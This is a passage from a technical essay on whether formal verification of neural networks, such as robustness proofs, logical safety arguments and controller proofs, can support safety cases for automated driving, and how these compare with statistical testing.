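for every image d in the ODD: E(N(d)) covers P(d).

This claim doesn't follow from the two premises, which say nothing about whether the labels are right. If the people who drew the labels tended to cut off outstretched arms, the enlarged boxes could cover every label and still leave arms uncovered. The argument needs four premises:

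| Premise | Content | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | E(N(d)) covers L(d) for every training image | measurements on the training images |
| Correct labels | L(d) covers P(d) for every training image | checks of the labels |
| Transitivity | if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C | geometry |
| Representative data | whatever holds between output and image throughout the training data also holds throughout the ODD | evidence that the training data match the ODD |

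In every training image, the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian, so by transitivity the enlarged box covers the pedestrian. Because the training data is assumed to be representative, the same holds in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues carried out both steps in the theorem prover PVS.

The missing premise also shows a problem with assigning confidence numbers to an informal argument. Researchers often combine confidence in separate pieces of evidence with Dempster's rule, part of the theory that KI Absicherung's partners applied to a robustness argument. If an engineer is 100% confident in the two original premises, the rule may give 100% confidence in the claim, even though the claim doesn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is only an upper bound. Other rules for combining evidence have the same limitation, because none can account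 for an unstated premise.

### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

The PVS proof treats the network as an unknown function from images to boxes. It contains neither the network's parameters nor the factors 1.9 and 1.2, so its length does not depend on the size of the network.

Proofs about networks are much more sensitive to size. For an object-detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN replaced the main part of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network to simplify verification. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, likewise trained small steering networks for verification, because their method needs more computation for larger networks.

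A proof about the argument can also remain useful after retraining. Engineers must remeasure the boxes for the new network, but they can keep the rest of the derivation. A proof about the old network's parameters does not apply to the new ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore expect the extra effort of writing an argument in logic to be worthwhile over many rounds of development.

The drawback is that a valid argument can rest on a false premise, and their example contains one. They call their version of the premise about representative data "extremely strong" and use it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it is true only if the training data already contains every image in the ODD.

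Suppose a function G assigns one box, A, to every training image and a different box, B, to every other image. The statement "G(d) is A" is true for every training image d, so by the premise it must be true for every image in the ODD. But G assigns A only to training images, so the ODD cannot contain any other images.

If an engineer now adds the obvious fact that the car will encounter new images, the premises contradict each other. Any claim follows from contradictory premises, so the theorem prover would also accept a proof that the car never hits anybody.

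The derivation would also work with the weaker premise that if the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the training images, they also do so in the ODD. This premise could at least be true, but it is most of what the carmaker wanted to show. Cheng and colleagues leave replacing the premise with something measurable to future work.

### A worst case instead of a measurement

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, tried to depend less on the training data. With funding from the same Bavarian ministry, they derived the enlargement factor mathematically instead of measuring it. If the IoU between the predicted box and the label is always at least α, then multiplying the width and height of the box by

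k = (2 − α)/α

always makes it cover the label. No smaller factor works in every case.

For α = 0.5, the factor is 3. The worst case is a box that has the same height as the label but covers only its left half. If the label is 100 pixels wide, the centre of the box is 25 pixels from the label's left edge and 75 from its right edge. The box grows around its centre, so its half-width has to increase from 25 to 75 pixels to cover the whole label.

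The general proof uses the overlap between the predicted box and the label. The overlap lies inside the label and has at least α times its area, so its width and height are each at least α times the label's. Enlarging the overlap by k therefore covers the label, wherever the overlap lies within it. The predicted box contains the overlap, so enlarging the box by k also covers the label.

Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with measurements from the detector YOLOv5s, using a set of 820 simulated street images for training. For the widths of cars, they found:

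| Lowest IoU allowed (α) | Proved factor | Largest measured | Average measured | Average plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

The middle row is a good argument for worst-case analysis. The average car needs hardly any enlargement, but at least one car in the training data needed a factor of 2.26. A post-processor set to 1.78, which allows a margin of six standard deviations, would have left part of that car uncovered.

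However, the proved factor of 3 would turn a car 2 metres wide into an obstacle 6 metres wide, which could easily block the next lane. A planner that always keeps some distance from objects reduces the enlargement needed. If it adds a buffer X on each side, and objects of that type never appear wider than W, the post-processor only has to enlarge by a factor of k − 2X/W or 1, whichever is larger. For cars, Schuster and colleagues set W to 7.43 metres, the diagonal of the largest car they consider. A buffer of 50 cm then lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87. With α = 0.9, a buffer of about 82 cm would make the enlargement unnecessary.

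Schuster and colleagues write that the measured factor depends on how well the training data generalise, and that their worst-case factor doesn't. That is true of the formula, but the safety claim also requires the IoU to stay above α on the road, which only data or a proof about the network can support. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there is no box to enlarge, a problem they leave to later research. The theorem also guarantees only that the enlarged box covers the label, so the safety argument still needs the premise that the labels are correct.

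### Safe AI Engineering

Safe AI Engineering, a much larger German project, now includes work on formal safety arguments. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028, has a budget of €34.5 million and builds on KI Absicherung, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The federal economics ministry funds the project, whose 24 partners include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Bosch, ZF, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab and the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the software company Luxoft coordinate it together, according to DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering*.

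The partners have again chosen pedestrian detection as their example. They plan three use cases, which DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* describes as ranging from static scenes to complex, dynamic traffic. The partners draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Fraunhofer IKS co-leads the work on what it calls the "formal underpinning" of the safety argumentation. It wants to derive safety requirements and acceptance criteria from the standards, write the requirements as contracts, and show that the components and the complete function fulfil them. A formalised method should then demonstrate the argument's integrity, validity and confidence, and "quantify the degree of contractual fulfilment". A proof that a property holds for every input does not allow for degrees of fulfilment, so this is mainly a plan for weighing evidence rather than verifying networks, and it does not support requiring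 robustness proofs.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, a paper from the project by researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, Luxoft and Bosch, show what such a calculation could look like. They use subjective logic, which describes confidence in a statement by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual values are

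b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Each link in the argument also has its own values for how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false. Engineers could record the reasons for these values at assurance claim points.

In a small example, Herd and colleagues give each link a belief of 0.95 when its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds some doubt. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. The inputs to these calculations are assumed rather than measured on a real system.

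This partly answers the objection to Dempster's rule, since a reviewer can doubt an inference even when the evidence for it is perfect. But someone still has to notice the gap. If nobody thinks about the labels in the pedestrian example, the link may still get its 0.95 and the calculation won't reveal the gap, whereas in PVS the same step fails. A carmaker could sensibly use both methods, since logical deduction is better at finding missing premises and subjective logic is better at handling premises that are only partly supported.

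The calculation also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset. They also acknowledge that experts still have to supply many of the numbers.

Another paper from the project, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* by Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), describes how to update confidence in a safety argument while the car is driving. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 that it performs well enough. A monitor then examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame.

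Adding these counts to the test results would hardly change the belief. Five violations in ten frames would lower it only to 0.954. The four researchers therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief when violations occur. In their simulations, the belief dropped after violations and then recovered slowly. This seems sensible for a safety monitor, but the monitor needs the cones' true positions. The simulator supplies these, whereas a car on a real road would need another source.

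Neither paper verifies a network. One argument uses only counts of what the cone detector found and missed, and the small example in the other paper contains no network. The project presented its work at a midterm event in Hannover on 16 September 2026. IAA TRANSPORTATION's announcement, *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*, lists methods, standards and key issues for safe AI as the focus and doesn't mention formal verification. The partners could still add it by February 2028.

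## Does a proved robustness property answer a safety requirement?

When a safety argument rests on a robustness proof, the premise most open to doubt is the one that connects pixel values to pedestrians.

Suppose a carmaker requires the detector to find the pedestrian in each of 10,000 reference images as long as noise changes no pixel value by more than five steps out of 255. The requirement specifies the input set and the expected output, so each image has a yes or no answer. If a sound verifier proves the property for all 10,000 images, the carmaker has met the requirement in full.

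There is published support for accepting robustness proofs. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a page of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, write that solver-based methods "can provide sound assurances" against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, report that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at high safety integrity levels, its counterpart to the ASILs. But they add that the edition then in force did not recommend AI for such systems, so the recommendation supports proofs in general more than proofs about networks.

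In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness should be stated explicitly because it concerns inputs that are not in the data, so a network cannot learn it from data alone.

One argument against is that a hazard analysis leads to safety requirements nobody can state in pixel values, such as "do not hit a person who is crossing 30 metres ahead in the rain". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the supplier DENSO, fortiss and Audi, describes formal verification of camera networks as extremely challenging, both for this reason and because such networks can have millions of neurons.

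The toy detector is provably stable around the scene (0.8, 0.3). A pedestrian in dark clothes might have a brightness of 0.2 against a background of 0.15. In that scene, h₁ is 0.05 and h₂ is 0, so m is −0.05 and the detector misses the pedestrian. The proof is still correct around the first scene, but a requirement to detect pedestrians at night covers both scenes.

### What the TIGARS project concluded

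The most direct criticism of robustness proofs comes from TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, another page of the York guidance, summarise its position. Both worked at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. They use the term "pointwise robustness" for local robustness and list three limitations that apply whichever verifier an engineer uses:

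- It is difficult to define meaningful regions and manipulations.
- The neighbourhoods in current use are arbitrary and conservative.
- Nobody can list all the points around which the output should stay the same, because nobody can predict all future inputs.

They conclude that it is "unclear what assurances, if any, a pointwise robustness analysis would provide".

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020), the project's longer notes, explains that distance in pixel values is a poor measure of what people see. A simple calculation supports this. Hardly anyone would notice if every pixel value in a photograph rose by three steps, yet the new photograph would lie outside the neighbourhood with ε = 2/255. Conversely, if a pedestrian at night is only 20 steps brighter than the background, darkening the figure by 10 steps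 and brightening the background by 10 makes the pedestrian disappear. The new image lies within ε = 10/255 of the original, although "pedestrian" is no longer the right answer.

Bloomfield and colleagues also object that research on pointwise robustness assumes an unusual attacker, who must change an image without anyone noticing, whereas a real attacker could cover a stop sign. They "fail to see the claim" that a proof of pointwise robustness could support.

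That goes too far, because ordinary camera noise changes images without any attacker. Suppose a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one step to each value. In a photograph with 3,072 values, about 38 will change by more than two steps, so a proof with ε = 2/255 covers practically none of the noisy versions. With ε = 5/255, it covers all but about one in 8,600. An engineer can therefore use the proof to support a claim about noise after measuring the camera's noise and choosing ε accordingly. The TIGARS criticism is right about engineers who copy ε from a research benchmark, because their proof can't support that claim.

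Khlaaf and Ryan are more positive about networks whose task already has a precise specification. Their example is Reluplex, a solver that researchers applied to networks for aircraft collision avoidance. A conventional system already did this task with a large lookup table, so engineers could state what the networks had to do. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that some vehicle planning functions could be suitable too, but vision may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety.

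The project also used formal tools to check the software around a network. Its researchers ran Polyspace, an industrial bug finder, on the source code of the object detector YOLO, which two partners had used in an early speed controller for a golf buggy. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code and a demonstration function in which the display and the detector could access the same stored image at the same time. If this simultaneous access corrupted the image, the detector could miss an object. A robustness proof would not reveal such a bug, because it concerns only what the network calculates from the input it receives.

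### Rotating a car by 5 degrees

According to clause 5.1 of the published ISO/IEC 24029-2, users can verify robustness to environmental changes "by using relevant proxy specifications". A proxy specification replaces a condition in the world with a change to the input that a verifier can handle. The clause does not explain how to show that a proxy is relevant.

Its example of a car image rotated by up to 5 degrees tests the idea well because the rotation changes the pixels so much. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, points at the left and right edges move by about 84 pixels. No useful ε would be large enough to include this change, but a single angle describes the whole set of rotations, and an engineer can relate that angle to something physical. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) was an early use of this kind of specification. It verified robustness to image transformations,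 whereas earlier work had considered changes to individual pixels.

An image rotates in this way when the camera turns about its viewing direction, for example because the car it is mounted on leans. If the left and right wheels are 1.6 metres apart, a 5-degree lean raises one side by about 14 cm, roughly the height of a kerb. The proof could therefore support the claim that the detector still recognises a car ahead when its own car has two wheels on a kerb.

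Three things have to be true for this to work, and the verifier checks none of them:

| Condition | How it can fail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rotation model matches the camera | A real camera also moves when the car leans | Photographs from a camera tilted by known angles |
| The original label is right | A proof of stability then confirms a stable mistake | Independent checks of the labels |
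| The sampled images represent the domain | All the photographs show dry roads in daylight | Comparison of the images with the ODD |

The first condition is only approximately true even in this simple case. A camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road moves about 12 cm sideways when the car leans by 5 degrees, so nearby objects shift against the background. Rotating a photograph instead moves everything together and leaves empty corners where a real camera would see more of the street. Engineers could allow for both effects with a larger input set, but they would have to measure them first.

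Rotating the photograph in the example does not show the car from a different side, so the proof does not cover a car that has turned 5 degrees on the road. It also does not cover a car ahead that leans while the street behind it stays level.

Engineers also cannot assume that the labels are correct. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that both sensors and human annotators make errors, and that few verification methods can prove interesting properties of the data.

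Rain is much harder to replace with a proxy, because no single number describes it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how well networks label the parts of a scene in artificially corrupted images and in photographs of real bad weather. Average performance on the two kinds of image correlated strongly, so a company can use artificial rain to compare networks in testing. The correlation helps much less with proofs, because a proof about artificial rain holds only for images that the rain formula can produce, and a correlation between averages doesn't show that any real photograph is one of them.

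A neural network can learn the proxy instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes specifications that contain a generative model trained on real-world changes, so that the verifier covers everything this model can generate. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the generative model captures those changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues added a learned component near the output of a camera network to recognise when the property's input condition holds, and applied this method to an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to drive to. If the component fails to recognise the condition in some images, the proof may not cover them.

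Learned models therefore allow a proof where nobody has a formula, but the proof then depends on an assumption that only data can support. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) observes that earlier work often cannot prove that its models of perception are conservative relative to physical reality.

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem behind these examples the *embedding gap*. A user wants to state a requirement about things such as speeds, distances and switches, but a verifier accepts only conditions on lists of numbers.

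In their account, a function e turns an object into numbers, the network f processes them, and a function u turns the result back into something meaningful. A larger program s, such as the braking system, uses the answer. Proving that the whole program is safe takes three steps:

1. The network f has a property Ξ, stated in numbers.
2. Any network with property Ξ, combined with e and u, has a property Φ, stated in real-world terms.
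3. Any component with property Φ makes the program s satisfy its safety requirement Ψ.

For a car, Ψ might be "the car does not hit a pedestrian" and Φ "the detector finds every pedestrian within 30 metres". A robustness verifier handles only the first step.

The second step can cause trouble even for very simple inputs. Suppose an input is either "no" or "yes", coded as 0 and 1. Verifiers work faster if the user allows every number from 0 to 1, but they may then report a counterexample at a meaningless value such as 0.97, which would be a false alarm.

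The step may be impossible to state for camera images. Cordeiro and colleagues' examples of e, rescaling numbers and resizing images, have exact formulas, but for a requirement about people in the rain, e must also include the light, the lens and the weather. They also note that the set of inputs a network will receive in use usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers commonly approximate this set by small regions around the training inputs, so the property being checked is again local robustness.

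One proposed remedy is better specification languages, and the main example given is a tool called Vehicle. *Vehicle* (2022) demonstrates the tool on a simulated car that corrects its position in a cross-wind. The controller is a network with over 20,000 nodes that takes the current and previous readings of a position sensor as inputs. The tool connects a verifier's result about this network to a proof about the whole car in the theorem prover Agda. The paper admits that the task is hardly challenging and the network far larger than necessary, but the demonstration includes the network result, the proof about the car and the connection between them.

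Such a language prevents errors when an engineer knows the formula for e. It can't provide a formula for a street scene.

### Networks whose inputs have physical meaning

The embedding gap nearly disappears when each input is a measured quantity. For example, one property of the aircraft networks is that they must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write that situation as ranges for five measurements, such as distance and speed.

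A battery estimator like the one that RISE tested is a similar case in a car. Suppose its voltage sensor is accurate to within 5 millivolts, and the software rescales readings from 2.5 to 4.2 volts to between 0 and 1. The sensor's tolerance then corresponds to ε = 0.005/1.7, or about 0.003. An assessor can check this value against the sensor's data sheet, which would be impossible for an ε meant to represent rain. The input set may include voltage curves that no real battery produces. These make the property harder to prove, but a proof still covers every real curve in the set.

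fortiss, later a partner in KI Absicherung, published an automotive example early on. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, verified networks that suggest how a car should move on a motorway. The 84 inputs describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicles around it and the road. The safety property is that the network never suggests a large speed to the left when there is a vehicle on the left. More exactly, the limit applies to the mean of the range of movements that the network suggests.

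They turned each network into a MILP problem and searched for the highest leftward speed over all inputs with a vehicle on the left:

| Network | Highest leftward speed | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 10 neurons | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 layers of 20 neurons | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 layers of 25 neurons | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 layers of 40 neurons | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
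| 4 layers of 50 neurons | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 layers of 60 neurons | proved never above 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

For the largest network, the solver timed out before finding the exact maximum, but it did prove the limit of 3 m/s. All the networks were trained on the same data, but some output much higher speeds than others.

These global results about a driving function offer more than local proofs for photographs can, but their value as safety evidence depends on where the limit comes from. If two cars 1.8 metres wide drive in the middle of adjacent lanes 3.5 metres wide, there are 1.7 metres between them. A car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses that gap in less than 0.6 seconds. At 0.47 m/s it takes 3.6 seconds, which gives another system a chance to intervene. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues do not derive the limit from a requirement to avoid collisions, so the proof for the largest network,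 though correct, would be weak evidence of safety.

### Deriving the property from "never crash"

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have since supplied such a derivation. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a deliberately simple car at position p, which must stay above zero. At least once every T seconds, a network N chooses the car's velocity. The property to prove is

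for all p > 0: p + T·N(p) > 0.

Until the next decision, the car moves steadily from p towards p + T·N(p). Both positions are above zero, so every position between them is too. The same reasoning applies after each later decision, so a condition on one input and one output is enough to keep the car in the safe area however long the trip lasts.

For two cars in one lane, the condition depends on their stopping distances. A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop. If both cars brake at 5 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs 90 metres and a car ahead at 20 m/s needs 40, so the gap between them must be more than 50 metres. The network may postpone braking only if the car could still stop in time after the next decision. Prebet and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that a car controlled by any network meeting this condition never hits the car ahead, as long as their model of the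 cars is right.

They then checked a network with two layers of 16 neurons. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead could brake hard, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples in 1.9 hours. When the researchers simulated an example from each region with the car ahead braking, 8,713 ended in a crash. In 40 cases, the car would have crashed even if it had braked. This seemed to contradict their proof, but the cause turned out to be the simulator's coarse time steps.

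An earlier paper from the same group, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), derives properties for aircraft collision avoidance networks with six layers of 45 neurons. It covers intruders in level flight and excludes "clear of conflict" advice. In two of eight cases, it proves that the network's advice never leads to a collision from a state where one was avoidable. In the other six, it reports counterexamples.

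A proved property of a network can answer a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, at least in a model, but the model may not match the vehicle. In the standard settings of the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The written specification described real braking, so they had to train new networks before their property made sense. A proof about the original networks could have been mathematically correct but dangerous to rely on.

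The derivation also takes the position and speed of the car ahead as given. In a real car, these values might come from a camera. If the planner can tolerate a distance error of 2 metres, the engineers can add a safety margin and require the perception network to estimate the distance to within 2 metres. To prove that the network does so, they would again have to define the possible camera images.

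### What an assessor would have to accept

Deriving a provable property from a vehicle-level requirement would settle the dispute for a given function if an independent assessor accepted the derivation for a real product. The two Karlsruhe papers come closest, but they use a published case study and benchmarks rather than a vehicle that needed approval.

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a third page of the York guidance, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say verification should provide auditable evidence that a model meets its requirements on inputs outside the training data. They list "requirement encoding" as one of its activities. An assessor would have to concentrate on this step because only people can judge whether the formula expresses what the requirement means, while a second tool can check the mathematics.

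For a battery estimator, the assessor would need the hazard analysis that sets the limit on estimation error, the sensor tolerances that define the input set, the proved bound, and measurements showing that the sensors stay within tolerance as they age. Engineers know how to produce all of these, so battery estimators look like the most promising place to start.

For a pedestrian detector, an assessor is most likely to accept a narrow claim about camera noise. The carmaker could measure the noise at different temperatures and light levels, choose ε to cover it, and prove local robustness for images with checked labels. The assessor would still have to decide how far the results for these images apply to other images. Acceptance would establish that a robustness proof can support one claim in a perception argument. Acceptance of a battery estimator would not establish this, because its assessor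 would not have had to judge whether a formula describes what a camera sees.

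## What a proof adds to test results, and at what cost

Even if an assessor accepts a claim about camera noise, the carmaker still has to decide whether to spend money on proving it or on more tests. The choice depends on how much a proof would add to what the tests already establish.

### 3,000 tests without a failure

Suppose a team tests the detector on 3,000 images of pedestrians, drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, and the detector finds every pedestrian. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.1% that chance is about 5%, so the team has a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. In general, after n tests without a failure, this bound is about 3/n.

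The bound holds only if the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they mostly show the same street in the same light and may count as only a handful of independent tests. The bound also applies only to the conditions the team sampled, so images collected in summer give no bound for winter.

Even perfect sampling can miss a rare type of failure. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of them. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, so the detector can still meet the 0.1% bound. The 3,000 images have a 74% chance of containing no wheelchair. The test result also doesn't guarantee that the detector will work on any particular image the team hasn't tested.

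### 1,000 verification runs

Now suppose the team runs a verifier on 1,000 images from the same conditions, all of which the detector handles correctly. The team chooses ε to cover the camera's noise and gets 920 proofs, 50 counterexamples and 30 inconclusive results.

Each proof is exact, but only for the neighbourhood of its own image. For the other images the car will meet, the 920 successes are statistical evidence, like ordinary test results. The 95% lower confidence bound on the share of robust images is about 90%, counting the 30 inconclusive images as failures. Leaving them out would raise the measured share from 92% to almost 95%, which would be misleading because inconclusive images tend to be the difficult ones.

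In an assurance argument, the team could word the results like this:

| Evidence | Claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 successful tests | With 95% confidence, the detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians in the stated conditions | independent, representative images; correct labels |
| One proof | No change of up to ε in each pixel value makes the detector miss the pedestrian in this image | a correct label; a sound verifier; the same network in the car |
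| 920 proofs from 1,000 runs | With 95% confidence, at least 90% of images from the stated conditions have this property | representative images; correct labels; a sound verifier; the same network in the car |
| 50 counterexamples | The detector fails on these 50 inputs | running the network once on each input |
| 30 inconclusive results | none | – |

The 90% and the 99.9% from testing measure different things. On a robust image, the detector finds the pedestrian under every pattern of noise within ε. The failure rate under such noise is therefore at most the share of images that aren't robust, or about 10%. If the team instead added random camera noise to the 1,000 images and saw no failures, it could claim an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

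That lower figure holds only if the noise in the tests resembles the noise in the car. The 10% holds for any noise within ε, including noise from a faulty sensor or an attacker. Using the verifier therefore removes the assumption about noise, but it leaves the carmaker with a much weaker figure. To claim 0.1% in this way, the team would need about 3,000 proofs with no counterexamples or timeouts.

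The 50 counterexamples may be more useful to the engineers than the 920 proofs. An ordinary test on the same 1,000 images found no failures, but the verifier found 50, which the engineers can examine and perhaps use for training.

### The case for mainly statistical evidence

The best argument for relying on statistics comes from a car that regulators have approved. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The method estimates the risk of the whole system from designed experiments, field data and expert knowledge.

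Werling and colleagues assume that perception will sometimes fail. If a system is required, for example, to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road, enough testing will always find a case that violates the requirement. They therefore consider it unsuitable to demand, as ISO 26262 does, that engineers resolve every identified error. They instead ask how much harm the car is likely to cause, which is a question about probabilities.

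Measuring that probability only on the finished car leads to what they call the "Approval Trap": the company would need a large fleet and many years of driving. They avoid it by building in redundancy and measuring the parts separately. In their simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated failure rates are

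p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002.

The calculation adds one to each count of failures, so even the sensor with a perfect record gets a rate above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many encounters.

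A robustness proof for the camera would hardly change this calculation. The camera's measured failure rate already includes failures caused by noise, and a proof about some images doesn't show how much lower the true rate is.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray blinds two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, that alone adds 0.0001 to the failure rate, about nine times the calculated total. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters include no such event. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for sensors whose performance is linked.

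Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance targets for the AI component. Its contents list includes a section on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", but their criticism is about where the targets come from. A robustness proof has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide what share of images must be robust.

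In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues make a similar argument about driverless freight trains. Their target for obstacle detection is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,000 years for one train. They instead calculate that three modules with two channels each can meet the target at speeds up to 120 km/h, even if all sensors are cameras.

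Their design accepts a result only when all three modules agree, and otherwise the system falls back to a safe state. This suits a freight train better than a car, which could be hit from behind if it braked at every disagreement. Werling and colleagues therefore use a voting rule as a compromise, so that one sensor falsely detecting a pedestrian cannot stop the car.

Peleska and colleagues also improve the tests. They analyse the network's layers mathematically to divide all possible images into equivalence classes, then use these classes in statistical tests to estimate the remaining error probability with an upper confidence limit. In their view, engineers have to look inside the network in this way to justify the claim that the tests have covered it. The approach uses some of the same information about the network as a verifier does, but it produces a probability rather than a proof.

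### What sampling misses

Random tests put no useful bound on the risk from an attacker who can alter the image data, because the attacker doesn't draw from the tested distribution. An image that camera noise would produce once in a trillion years can appear every time in an attack. A proof covers all such attacks that stay within ε.

Even a deliberate search for attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, contains counterexamples that its developers designed to be hard to find. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of its 60 tasks. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that starts with a standard gradient-based attack, found none. These results show that an unsuccessful attack is poor evidence that no counterexample exists, although the tasks are synthetic and don't show how common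 such failures are in real detectors.

A local robustness verifier starts from a sampled image, so if the sample contains no wheelchairs, the proofs don't cover them. Proofs therefore work well for rare disturbances of familiar scenes, but they miss unfamiliar scenes, as tests do. Collecting more images of people in wheelchairs would extend the coverage of both proofs and tests.

### What current verifiers can prove

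Among the benchmarks in the 2026 competition, traffic sign recognition, object detection and adaptive cruise control are close to what a carmaker would want to verify. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Network | Time limit per task | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 480 seconds | 0 of 45 | 36 | 80% |
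| YOLO object detection | reduced YOLOv2 with 8,112 input values | about 300 seconds on average | 66 of 72 | 0 | 92% |
| Adaptive cruise control | size not given | about 100 seconds on average | 34 of 50 | 16 | 100% |

"Solved" means that the tool reached a correct answer, which may be that the network is not robust. The three traffic sign networks are an extreme case, because no tool proved any robustness property for them, although the best recognises over 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. The benchmark uses three images for each network and five sizes of disturbance. A counterexample at one size also holds at every larger size, so the 36 refuted properties come from at most nine pairs of network and image.

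The YOLO result is more encouraging, because most of the proofs took little more than two seconds. But the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 770 times as many values. The property also requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence. The benchmark's description sets no limit on how far the box may move, so a proof would not rule out a box that leaves part of a pedestrian uncovered.

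Feasibility depends on more than the number of parameters. The same tool proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Training also matters. The network in the YOLO benchmark was trained adversarially, which means it learned from images altered to mislead it.

Verification is also easier when only a few inputs vary. In another benchmark, one network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead, and a second estimates the vehicle's distance from those images. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Of 21 tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce.

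### The price in accuracy

Computing time is probably the smaller burden. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 images for each of six networks trained to be easy to certify. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit. Those timeouts alone add up to about 35 days on one machine, which is manageable for a carmaker.

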